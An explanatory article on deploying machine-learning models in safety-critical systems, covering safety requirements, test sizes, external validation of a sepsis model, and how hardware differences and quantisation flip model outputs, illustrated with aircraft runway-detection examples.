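# Deploying a machine-learning model safely: performance on the real hardware, tolerance of wrong outputs and safe updating

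## What a deployed model is and the three properties it needs

A machine-learning model is software whose behaviour comes from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match the examples closely enough. Engineers now build such models into aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone. Developers normally test the model first on images or records that were not used in training, and count the errors. Those tests measure the *trained model*, meaning the model as it stands after training, on the developers' computers. Safety depends on the *deployed model*, which is the model as engineers have converted it, installed it and run it in the working system. That system has its own sensors and processor, and other components act on the model's outputs.

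### How a model fits into a working system

A deployed model can be one part of a much larger system, as in a landing aid built by the Swiss company Daedalean. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, which the company studied jointly with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A forward-facing camera takes six images a second. One neural network, helped by conventional tracking software, finds the runway in the image. A second network receives a small crop around the runway and outputs six numbers that describe the runway's outline as the camera sees it. Conventional software combines those numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate where the aircraft is relative to the runway. A filter smooths the result and sends it to the aircraft's data bus, which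 carries messages between its instruments.

On one approach during the flight tests in Florida in March 2021, the guidance slightly underestimated the aircraft's distance from the runway and its height above it. The networks were not the cause. The database held a runway width that was slightly off, and the conversion software turned this into a wrong position. No test of the networks alone would have exposed the error. (The networks made mistakes of their own as well: between airports the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges, which looked like a runway with its two ends.)

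Errors can also grow as they pass between components. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a landing system in which a network marks the four corners of the runway and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. On 1,000 images, the solver's median position error was about 70 metres, or 2.2 per cent, when they gave it the exact corners. With the network's corners, the median rose to about 201 metres, or 5.9 per cent. A developer who measured only each corner's pixel error would not know either figure.

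The numerical examples from here on use an invented aircraft with a simpler system. Its camera takes six images a second during the last 100 seconds of an approach, so the model produces about 600 outputs per approach. Each output gives the runway's position in the image. The flight system, which is ordinary software, uses that position to calculate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centreline and above or below the planned descent path, then steers accordingly.

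The invented model also attaches a *confidence score* to each output, a number from 0 to 1 that should indicate how likely the output is to be right. Real systems use such scores to filter outputs. Theau and Ducoffe's system, for example, ignored any runway detection that scored below 0.25. But the model produces the score too, so the score can be wrong in the same situations as the answer. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) used a network that predicts an error margin for each runway corner. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, they warn that a model may be highly confident and severely wrong on images unlike those it learned from.

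### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. The model alone has no hazards, since a wrong runway position harms nobody if it is only written to a log file. One hazard of the invented aircraft is that it descends close to the ground, well to one side of the runway, while its guidance appears normal. For the Daedalean system, Balduzzi and colleagues analysed nearly the same condition, which they called "erroneous guidance while landing, not indicated". They treated the unannounced loss of guidance as a separate condition.

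Engineers derive *safety requirements* from a hazard. These are measurable conditions on a component of the system. For the runway model, they would include a limit on the error in its position estimate and a limit on how often the error may exceed that amount. Engineers start from the hazard because a developer who starts with the accuracy the model happens to reach, and then looks for a use, cannot know whether that accuracy is enough.

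A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as weather, lighting, sites or patient groups. Daedalean's system was intended for hard-surface runways, by day and in good visibility. The last test landing was in low light, well outside those conditions, and the system found no runway in the image and did not engage.

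The European aviation regulator uses "operational domain" for the whole system and "operational design domain" for the more detailed conditions on the part that contains the model, whereas the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole vehicle (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). Developers often describe the domain in little detail. For example, research on camera-based landing rarely sets out its operating domain in detail, according to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a public collection of runway images for such work.

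*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs that a model meets in use and those that its developers used for training and testing. It undermines a safety case quietly, because the test results remain true of the old inputs. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, list four ways in which it arises, and all of them could reach the invented aircraft:

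- The training data never represented the operating domain properly, or the operator has begun to use the system more widely than planned, say at airfields with snow on the ground.
- Equipment that supplies the model's inputs fails. A cracked lens would do it.
- An adversary interferes with the inputs on purpose.
- The world behind the data changes, as when an airport repaints its runway. People may also change their behaviour because of the model: pilots who come to trust the guidance might start flying approaches in worse visibility. Ashmore and colleagues regard changes of this kind as especially harmful.

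### Four stages and three properties

The same survey provides the framework for deployment. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and Calinescu and Paterson, of the University of York, set out to collect every kind of evidence that could show a model is safe enough for its intended use. They divided a model's life into four stages.

In *data management*, developers collect, clean, label and analyse examples, and split them into a training set and a separate verification set. In *model learning*, they choose a type of model and train it. In *model verification*, they test the trained model on the verification set and sometimes also prove particular properties mathematically. If it fails, they collect more data or train it further. In the last stage, *model deployment*, they place the verified model in a system alongside components that engineers developed by traditional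 methods.

Deployment consists of three activities. *Integration* is connecting the sensors to the model's inputs and the model's outputs to the rest of the system, and protecting that system against an occasional wrong output. *Monitoring* is watching the model and its surroundings during operation. *Updating* is managing changes to the model once it is in service.

Ashmore and colleagues then named three properties that a deployed model should have. A model is *fit-for-purpose* if it suits its intended purpose in the specific system that contains it, so the same model can be fit for purpose in one system and unfit in another. If the runway model's sideways error is usually a few metres, it may be accurate enough for a display that helps a pilot spot a wide runway ahead, but not for an autopilot that has to land on a narrow one. The property also requires grounds for believing that the model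 will perform as well in operation as it did in verification, because different hardware or inputs can make it perform worse. The onboard computer in Daedalean's prototype, for example, had so little power that the runway detector ran only once every 1.4 seconds, and in sharp turns the system lost the runway for a few seconds at a time.

A model is *tolerated* if the wider system can cope with its occasional wrong outputs. This property is needed because it is usually unreasonable to expect a learned model to be as reliable as conventional hardware or software. If the invented aircraft's model is right on 99.9 per cent of images and produces 600 outputs per approach, it will produce an average of six wrong outputs in every ten approaches. Better training can lower that number, but a designer cannot plan on it reaching zero. The system therefore has to detect wrong outputs and replace them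 with something usable, so the property depends mostly on the components around the model. The journal version of the survey, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2021), changed the word to "tolerable" but kept the substance.

A model is *adaptable* if engineers can change it easily once it is in service. All software changes, and the survey gives a reason to expect models to change faster than most: their makers can train the next version on data gathered in operation. The 2021 version adds changes in the operating environment and in the law as reasons to update. In *2.3 Implementing requirements using ML*, their practical guidance for engineers, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson mention applications with weekly or even nightly updates. That pace would be hard to maintain if the safety case took months to assemble.

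The framework organises evidence but sets no thresholds, and the survey offers no measurements showing that systems with all three properties have fewer accidents. It is useful because it separates questions that a single accuracy figure conflates. The runway model could meet its accuracy requirement even if the flight system that uses its outputs cannot handle a wrong one. It could also work well for a year in an aircraft whose makers have no safe way to replace the model.

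### What the survey left open

For the deployment stage, Ashmore and colleagues listed six problems that existing methods did not solve. The 2021 version repeats all six.

- Detecting distribution shift in time. Most methods need many operational inputs before they can detect a shift, and an aircraft on its final approach has 100 seconds. Methods that check inputs one at a time existed, but the problem is hardest for data with many dimensions, such as images. Work on it continues: *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a detector that runs beside the model in operation.
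- Recording enough for an investigation. After an accident, investigators need at least the model's inputs, and also its internal state if that changes during use. Nobody had settled what else to record, how often, or how long to keep it. The volume is a real constraint. A camera like Daedalean's, with 12.3 megapixels, would produce about 7.4 billion pixels in one 100-second approach.
- Providing a suitable measure of confidence. One candidate in 2019 required a way to measure the distance between any two inputs, which can be difficult to define.
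- Defining monitors that are flexible enough. A *monitor* is a component that judges, during operation, whether the system may use a model's output. A very strict one protects the aircraft but may reject so many good outputs that the model is no longer worth having. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant models, adds that monitors typically report only whether something has violated a constraint, without a figure for the probability of failure.
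- Understanding how independent two models can be. A designer might install several models and compare their answers, but this helps only to the extent that they fail on different images. Models that learned from the same data may well fail together.
- Monitoring and controlling diversity across a *fleet*, meaning all the units in service that run the model or a version of it. If a manufacturer releases an update gradually, aircraft with the old version and aircraft with the new one will be flying at the same time, and it has to know which is which and keep the differences within bounds.

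Updating received the least coverage in the survey. Of the twelve methods that Ashmore and colleagues found for the deployment stage, only two supported it, one by managing the update process and the other by controlling diversity across a fleet. They suggested that this might be because few manufacturers, if any, then had large numbers of autonomous systems in operation. The 2021 version still listed only two. More recent work has not solved the problem either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine learned models with physical equipment, argues that certification based only on a snapshot taken before deployment suits such systems poorly, because they may keep changing. It proposes safety cases that tie each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that data from operation can strengthen or overturn the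 claim.

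## Deciding whether a model performs well enough for its system

An accuracy figure does not show that a model is fit for purpose until someone has worked out what accuracy the system needs. The University of York has published a method for this called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which produces part of a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the stages to a car that has to obey stop signs.

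### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

The first stage does not depend on machine learning at all. The hazard is that the car enters a junction at speed because it has not noticed the stop sign. Engineers turn this into a requirement on the component that detects signs, in four steps:

1. They decide how many missed signs are acceptable. A comparison with a careful and competent human driver might give a permitted number per 1,000 miles.
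2. They divide by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet in 1,000 miles. This gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.
3. They work out in how many images the detector has to find the sign. The camera takes many images of each sign, so the answer depends on the frame rate and on how the decision software combines detections.
4. They calculate how far away the car must be when it detects the sign, using its maximum speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road.

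The detector must therefore find the sign, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of it. A car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind, so the probability of a false detection must be below 1 per cent per image. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign on a slip road does not apply to the main carriageway.

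These figures are illustrative, but they show how much a requirement depends on the rest of the system. At ten images a second, a 1 per cent rate would still permit a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only if the car never brakes based on a single image.

In the second stage, engineers turn these requirements into quantities they can measure on a model. A typical sign detector draws boxes on an image but does not measure distances in metres. Testers score each box by its overlap with the correct one, and commonly summarise the results as *mean average precision*, a number from 0 to 1 that accounts for missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Paterson and colleagues require at least 0.90. To justify that threshold, engineers have to calculate real distances from the development images and show that any model meeting it also meets the three requirements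 on the component.

This is the weakest part of the example, because a model could find fewer signs and make fewer false detections while its combined score stays the same. Hawkins and colleagues warn against over-reliance on a single measure and point out that errors of the same type can differ in danger, since reading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than reading it as 70. The 2025 paper lists the definition of precise metrics among its open questions.

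The model must also reach 0.90 in bad conditions. In the example, the developers vary rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. With three or four levels for each, there are 1,728 combinations, and the developers want images of every combination that can occur. They also make simulated fog thicker until the score drops below 0.90, then compare that level with the thickest fog they expect in normal operation.

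Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and check whether it behaves safely. Even then, they may have to return to the hazard analysis. While a decision-support system for prostate cancer was in use, its makers found that the model could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue. This was a new hazardous condition, so they had to re-evaluate their original analysis.

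### The runway model's share of the risk

The hazard for the hypothetical aircraft is a low descent to one side of the runway while its guidance appears normal. Suppose its makers allow this once in a million landings. Hawkins and colleagues name three possible sources for such a figure: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the judgement of experts and users.

The model does not carry the whole burden. Suppose the aircraft's other defences, such as a comparison with other instruments and the pilot's own view of the runway, catch 99 per cent of sustained errors. Only one sustained error in 100 then leads to the hazard, so the makers can divide the system's limit by that fraction:

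permitted rate for the model = (1 / 1,000,000) ÷ (1 / 100) = 1 / 10,000

The model may therefore be persistently wrong in at most one landing in 10,000. Suppose the flight system ignores one or two wrong outputs in a row but begins to follow the error at the third, a third of a second after the first. The model then counts as persistently wrong, and the landing as a failure, if three or more consecutive outputs are outside the permitted error. The permitted error in pixels must vary with distance from the runway, because a sideways error of ten metres covers about three times as many pixels at one kilometre as at three.

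In a cheaper aircraft whose other defences catch only 90 per cent of sustained errors, the same model is allowed such an error in at most one landing in 100,000. A model that only just met the first aircraft's limit is therefore unfit for this one. Similarly, the requirements on a cancer-screening model depend on whether an independent clinician examines its output.

Whether a model performs well enough also depends on the software around it. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) covers simulated aircraft that use a camera to taxi along a runway. In some positions the vision model's error was large enough to count as a failure on its own, yet the aircraft stayed safe, probably because the planning software compensated for the error. If the requirement had been on prediction error alone, the model would have failed it in positions where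 the system worked.

The 99 per cent figure needs its own evidence, since an optimistic value directly relaxes the requirement on the model. Pilots may trust automated guidance too readily, and automatic checks can miss some kinds of error. Valentin and colleagues found that their check on predicted runway corners became less effective as the corner errors grew more correlated, and that it could not detect perfectly correlated errors. The makers therefore have to measure how well the defences catch the errors that this model actually makes.

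### How many landings a test needs

The simplest test of the requirement is to run many landings and accept the model only if none fails. Let *p* be the true probability that the model is persistently wrong during a landing. The probability that it gets through one landing is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it gets through *n* independent landings is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The testers want a model at the limit, with *p* = 1/10,000, to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing. They solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*:

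n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So 29,956 independent landings without a failure support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the permitted rate gives a close approximation, 30,000. If the aircraft had no other defences, the model would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit alone, and the test would need about three million landings.

The test can also reject good models. A model that fails once in 100,000 landings has a tenth of the maximum acceptable failure rate, but it still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the 29,956 landings. The testers could allow one failure, but they would then need about 47,400 landings. They have to set the number of landings and allowed failures before they start, because testers who keep extending the test until the result looks acceptable will pass bad models more than 5 per cent of the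 time.

An aircraft making ten test landings a day would need more than eight years to complete the testing. Developers would probably have to simulate most of the approaches, and would then need evidence that the model makes the same errors on simulated images as on real ones.

This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and images from the same landing are not. At 600 images per approach, 30,000 images amount to only 50 landings. Fifty landings without a failure rule out, at the same confidence, only failure rates above about 5.8 per cent. The evidence is weaker still if all 50 landings were on one runway on one afternoon. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) dealt with part of this problem by dividing its runway detector's data by runway rather than by image. Otherwise a model could train on one picture of a runway and be tested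 on an almost identical one.

### Accuracy per image and failures per landing

Suppose the developers report that the runway model is right on 99.9 per cent of images. Whether it meets the limit depends on how the errors are distributed.

If errors are independent, the probability that three particular outputs in a row are all wrong is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. An approach of 600 images has 598 places where such a run could start, so about 6 approaches in 10 million would contain one. That would be well below the model's limit of one in 10,000.

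If the errors cluster completely, the model is right on every image in 999 approaches and wrong on every image in the thousandth. Its accuracy per image is still 99.9 per cent, but it fails ten times as often as the limit allows.

Short bursts are worse still. Say that after each wrong output the next one is wrong half the time, and that the overall accuracy stays the same. An average approach then contains 0.3 bursts of errors, and a quarter of all bursts reach three outputs. About 7 approaches in 100 would contain a run of three or more, roughly 700 times the permitted rate. (Complete clustering does less damage by this count because it packs 600 errors into a single landing.)

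Independence is the least plausible of the three assumptions. Successive images are a sixth of a second apart and show almost the same scene, so whatever confused the model in one image is probably still there in the next. Glare on a wet runway, for example, may last for most of an approach. Testers therefore need to replay whole approaches and record the longest run of wrong outputs in each, because they can't calculate it from the accuracy per image.

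### Weighting the results and testing each slice

The landings in a test are rarely a fair sample of the landings in service. Paterson and colleagues advise testers to look for realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, so the test set contains a larger share of them than normal use does. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes the raw failure rate a poor estimate of the rate in service. To get a better estimate, testers divide the cases into *slices*, defined subsets such as night landings. They multiply each slice's failure rate by the share of real landings expected to fall in it, and add up the results.

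The table applies this to the runway model, though in practice testers would know its failure rates only roughly. The test set contains equal numbers of landings from three slices, but two operators fly different mixes of those slices.

| Slice | Landings in which the model is persistently wrong | Share of test | Share for operator A | Share for operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1 in 50,000 | 33.3% | 80% | 65% |
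| Night | 1 in 10,000 | 33.3% | 15% | 15% |
| Low sun ahead | 1 in 1,000 | 33.3% | 5% | 20% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **3.7 in 10,000** | **0.8 in 10,000** | **2.3 in 10,000** |

Using the unweighted test result would mean rejecting the model for every operator. When the result is weighted for operator A, the model meets the limit of one in 10,000. For operator B, which often lands facing a low sun, the model fails at more than twice the permitted rate.

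Even for operator A, the weighted average hides the model's failure rate when the sun is low, which is ten times the overall limit. The model's good performance at noon does not make those flights safer. The makers could set a limit for each slice or exclude low sun from the operating domain. Exclusion would bring operator A's rate down to about 0.3 in 10,000, provided that the aircraft or its pilot can recognise low sun and stop using the guidance.

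Proving a separate limit for each slice takes a lot of testing. A zero-failure test of the one-in-10,000 limit needs 29,956 landings in every slice, or nearly 90,000 for three. Choosing the slices also requires some knowledge of where the model is likely to be weak. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model by the company DeepMind for predicting acute kidney failure. Its reported accuracy was very high, but 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were men. An overall accuracy figure from similar data would reflect almost entirely how the model performs on men, and a serious weakness in women would hardly change it.

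### Why a good test result may not carry over

Weighting assumes that developers know the mix of cases and that the model performs on each slice in service as it did in the test. Each of the four causes of distribution shift breaks one or both assumptions in a different way.

*Unrepresentative data* makes the test wrong from the start. In the stop-sign example, the developers' images came from Germany although the car was meant for British roads, so they had to find and remove images of signs that do not exist in Britain. Noticing that images are missing is harder than removing the wrong ones. If a runway with unusual markings appears nowhere in the data, it has no slice and no weight, so it contributes nothing to the calculated failure rate.

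With *failing input systems*, the model receives a distorted version of a world that hasn't changed. Developers can test for this before deployment by deliberately damaging inputs, such as blurring images or blacking out part of the frame. They can also specify which equipment must be working before a pilot may use the guidance.

Weighting slices by their past frequency does not work against a deliberate attack. An attacker who arranges lights on a field to resemble a runway will choose the pattern that fools the model most reliably, so past landings do not show how often such patterns will appear. A slice with a weight of almost zero may therefore be the one that matters.

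*Changes in the world* can alter either the cases or their mix. Hawkins and colleagues note that models that predict deaths among intensive-care patients with COVID-19 are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria. Those criteria vary with demand and capacity, so a hospital that runs short of beds may admit only sicker patients. The model is then used on a different population, although the disease has not changed.

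Pilots' trust in the model can also change the mix. If operator A's pilots trusted the model enough to accept more landings into low sun, the operator's mix would move towards operator B's. If the extra landings replaced ones in clear daylight, the model would reach its limit of one in 10,000 when about 7 per cent of landings were in low sun. Makers can try to detect such shifts once the model is in service, but they can look for some of them earlier by testing the model somewhere new.

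### External validation: a sepsis model in new hospitals

*External validation* tests a model on cases from outside the setting where it was built, preferably with people who did not build it running the test. The results can greatly change the assessment of a model's performance, as they did for one that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the first version of this model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

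Researchers usually judge such models by the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies totalling 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Earlier research on admitted patients, summarised in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that at the usual alert thresholds the model caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases and 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

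In 2022, Epic released a revised version that hospitals can tune on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The model updates its scores every 15 minutes. The researchers collected these live scores from when each system began using the model, and discarded any from after the onset of sepsis. They also ran the old version silently for comparison.

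The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases varied between sites. It was a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients who triggered an alert developed sepsis.

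The results looked better than they were for patients as a whole because the study excluded some patients with missing inputs. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. They made up 30.1 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent.

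Doctors' responses to the alerts could also have affected the result. Doctors may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics after seeing an alert, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so an alert could have made a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

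In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by studying the new version while staff could not see its scores. They examined 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using the model without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score from the relevant period of each stay, but 0.62 when they assessed predictions hour by hour. Assessing by the hour also raised the number of false alerts for every true one from 6 to 24. As with the runway model, counting whole cases led to a different verdict from counting single outputs. Here the count by case was more favourable, partly because it ignored false alerts that came well before a patient developed sepsis.

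A hospital would need to weight the results by age to match its own patients, because the model's performance varied with age. People over 69 accounted for 550 of the 1,049 sepsis cases, and in that group the AUC per stay was only 0.75. Among patients who did not develop sepsis, the model flagged about a third of those over 69 at the chosen threshold, compared with fewer than one in 100 of those under 34.

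## Why hardware changes what a model outputs

The sepsis model performed differently in new hospitals because the patients and their records were different. A model's outputs can also change on the same cases when the hardware changes. The *target hardware* is the processor and related electronics on which the deployed model runs. In a small aircraft, it may be much less powerful than the developers' computers. Its processor may add numbers in a different order, engineers may have stored the model's numbers with fewer digits to make it fit, and the camera may be a different type from the one that took the training images.

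Most of the resulting differences are too small to matter, but some change the answer. A *flip* occurs when two versions or installations of a model give different answers to the same input.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. When a result needs more digits, the processor rounds it.

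Rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 can give 0 or 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, so a processor that adds the 1 first rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000 and ends with 0. A processor that subtracts first gets 0, then adds 1 and ends with 1. Both results are valid under the format's rules.

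Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and adds up the products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into blocks, adds up many blocks at once and then combines the subtotals. The fastest split depends on the chip, so the supporting software uses different routines for the same operation on different chips.

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* with a sum whose exact answer is 1. They summed the squares of 10,000 numbers, all equal to 0.01, on two Nvidia GPUs. The A100 returned 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returned 0.99999905.

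Chips also differ in precision. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) describes how one widely used toolkit multiplies two tables of 32-bit numbers when the program doesn't specify a precision. It keeps 8 significant binary digits of each number on Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs), 11 on Nvidia's GPUs, and all 24 on an ordinary Intel processor. The same line of code therefore works to between two and three decimal digits on a TPU and about seven on the Intel processor.

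The same model may give different results even on a single machine. Before a model runs, a *compiler* translates it into instructions for the chip. On a GPU, the compiler may time several routines and keep the fastest, so compiling the same model again can select a different routine that adds numbers in a different order.

### When a small difference changes the answer

Suppose a model gives every possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. On the developers' computer, the top score is *a* and the second is *b*. On the target hardware, each score moves up or down by at most *e*. The original winner still scores at least *a* − *e*, and no rival can score more than *b* + *e*. The winner therefore stays ahead if

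a − e > b + e, which is the same as a − b > 2e

So the answer can change only where the top two scores are less than 2*e* apart. (At exactly 2*e*, they could at most tie.)

The invented aircraft's model scores each strip of tarmac in the image and reports the position of the one with the highest score. In one image, it gives the runway 0.52 and a parallel taxiway 0.49. If the hardware changes each score by at most 0.01, the model still reports the runway's position, because the runway scores at least 0.51 and the taxiway at most 0.50. If scores can change by 0.02, the model could report the taxiway's position instead, with the taxiway at 0.51 and the runway at 0.50.

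A near-tie does not always produce a flip, because both scores may rise together. The condition still means that the number of flips depends on how often the top two scores are nearly tied, as well as on how much the hardware changes them. If the top two scores are less than 2*e* apart in one image in 500, at most 1.2 of the 600 outputs in an average approach can flip. Those flips would probably come in runs, like the model's other errors, and a run of three is enough to mislead the flight system.

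Slightly different conditions apply to other kinds of output. A confidence score can cross a fixed threshold only if it was within *e* of that threshold, because only one number changes. The runway's position is a measurement, so it shifts a little even when the model has picked the right strip. If the permitted error in some image is 12 pixels and changing the hardware shifts the position by at most 0.01 pixels, an output can become unacceptable only if its error was already above 11.99 pixels. A shift of 5 pixels would be nearly half the permitted error.

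The calculation is reliable only if the value of *e* is accurate. Engineers who measure the largest shift in a sample of images cannot be sure that the next image won't produce a larger one. Möller and colleagues also demonstrated that someone who tampers with a model before installation can exploit hardware differences.

### Storing the model with fewer bits

*Quantisation* means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and many small processors handle it faster. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the savings in *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, an early study of models moved from servers to phones and web browsers. Quantisation shrank one image classifier from 129 to 33 megabytes and, on one Android phone, cut the time to process the test images from 1,596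 seconds to 323.

A simple form of quantisation divides a range of values into equal steps and stores each weight as a whole number of steps. With 8 bits, those whole numbers can run from −127 to 127. For weights between −*R* and *R*, the calculation is:

step = R / 127

stored number = weight / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

value the model uses = stored number × step

With a range of 1, the step is about 0.00787. A weight of 0.300 is then 38.1 steps, which rounds to 38, so the model uses 0.299. With a range of 8, the step is about 0.0630. The same weight is then 4.76 steps, which rounds to 5, so the model uses 0.315. The error is about 19 times as large, although the number of bits is the same.

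Engineers may need the wider range because one other weight in the group is as large as 8. They can reduce the rounding error this causes by giving each small group of weights its own range, or by capping the few very large values. The choice of range matters even more with 4 bits, because each weight must then be stored as a whole number from −7 to 7.

| Bits | Range | Step | Value used for a weight of 0.300 |
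|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.299 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.063 | 0.315 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.143 | 0 |

In the last row, the weight has disappeared from the model altogether.

These rounding errors partly cancel in a long sum. Suppose a unit adds 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, using 8-bit weights between -1 and 1. Each weight can be off by half a step, or 0.0039, so the sum could be off by as much as 3.9. If the rounding errors are independent, the sum is typically off by only about 0.07. A large model contains many such sums, and each layer's output feeds the next, so it is hard to calculate in advance how far the final scores will move.

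The numbers that pass between layers also need a range, which depends on the inputs. In a step called *calibration*, engineers run the model on sample images, record how large the numbers become and set the ranges to match. If the runway model's sample contained no night approaches, the ranges might cut off values that only night images produce.

The choice of calibration sample can matter a good deal. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) covers vision models that several conversion tools had reduced to 8 bits for use on small devices. For one model, recalibrating on a different sample undid 46 per cent of the flips. Keeping the affected operations in floating point undid between 95.7 and 99.5 per cent across four models, so the reduced precision caused nearly all the flips.

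### Flips that an accuracy figure hides

Storing weights with fewer bits reduces accuracy much more in some models than in others. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, tested small language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, first with 16-bit weights and then with 4-bit weights. LFM2 2.6B lost 1.25 percentage points, Qwen2.5 3B lost 8.2 and SmolLM2 1.7B lost 20. Another model's first 4-bit conversion failed numerically, producing "not a number" instead of scores. A model in that state can still return something that looks like an answer, so a tester who saw only its results might mistake it for a weak model. A corrected conversion scored higher than any other language model of its type in the study.

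More answers can change than a small loss of accuracy suggests. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantised a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. Quantising it to 4 bits barely changed its accuracy but flipped 265 of 9,000 answers, or about 3 per cent. It also moved the model's scores towards those it gives when an averaged image replaces the real one, so the picture had less influence on the scores, even for many questions where the answer stayed the same.

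Rounding can change many of a model's answers but barely affect its accuracy, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports a test of a language model that judges which of two answers is better. Rounding to 4 bits changed 6.37 per cent of the model's decisions but raised its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, because 96 decisions went from wrong to right and 94 went from right to wrong. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Dutta and colleagues had already shown that compressed language models could keep their accuracy while many answers flipped in both directions.

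Flips from quantisation mostly occur where the 2*e* condition suggests. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tests a model that chooses between options, comparing quantised versions with the unquantised original. The original gave its best answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3 per cent of the questions. Those questions contained 98 and 100 per cent of the flips in two 8-bit versions, but only 86 and 90 per cent in two 4-bit versions.

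The remaining flips are the worrying ones, because a system that accepted only confident answers would still accept them. One 4-bit version flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original model had given with at least 90 per cent confidence. A 4-bit version of a larger model flipped 28 of 19,233, or about one in 690. Neither of the larger model's 8-bit versions flipped any answer that confident. A language model's flip rate is weak evidence of a runway detector's, but at one in 690, a landing approach with 600 outputs would contain 0.9 such flips on average.

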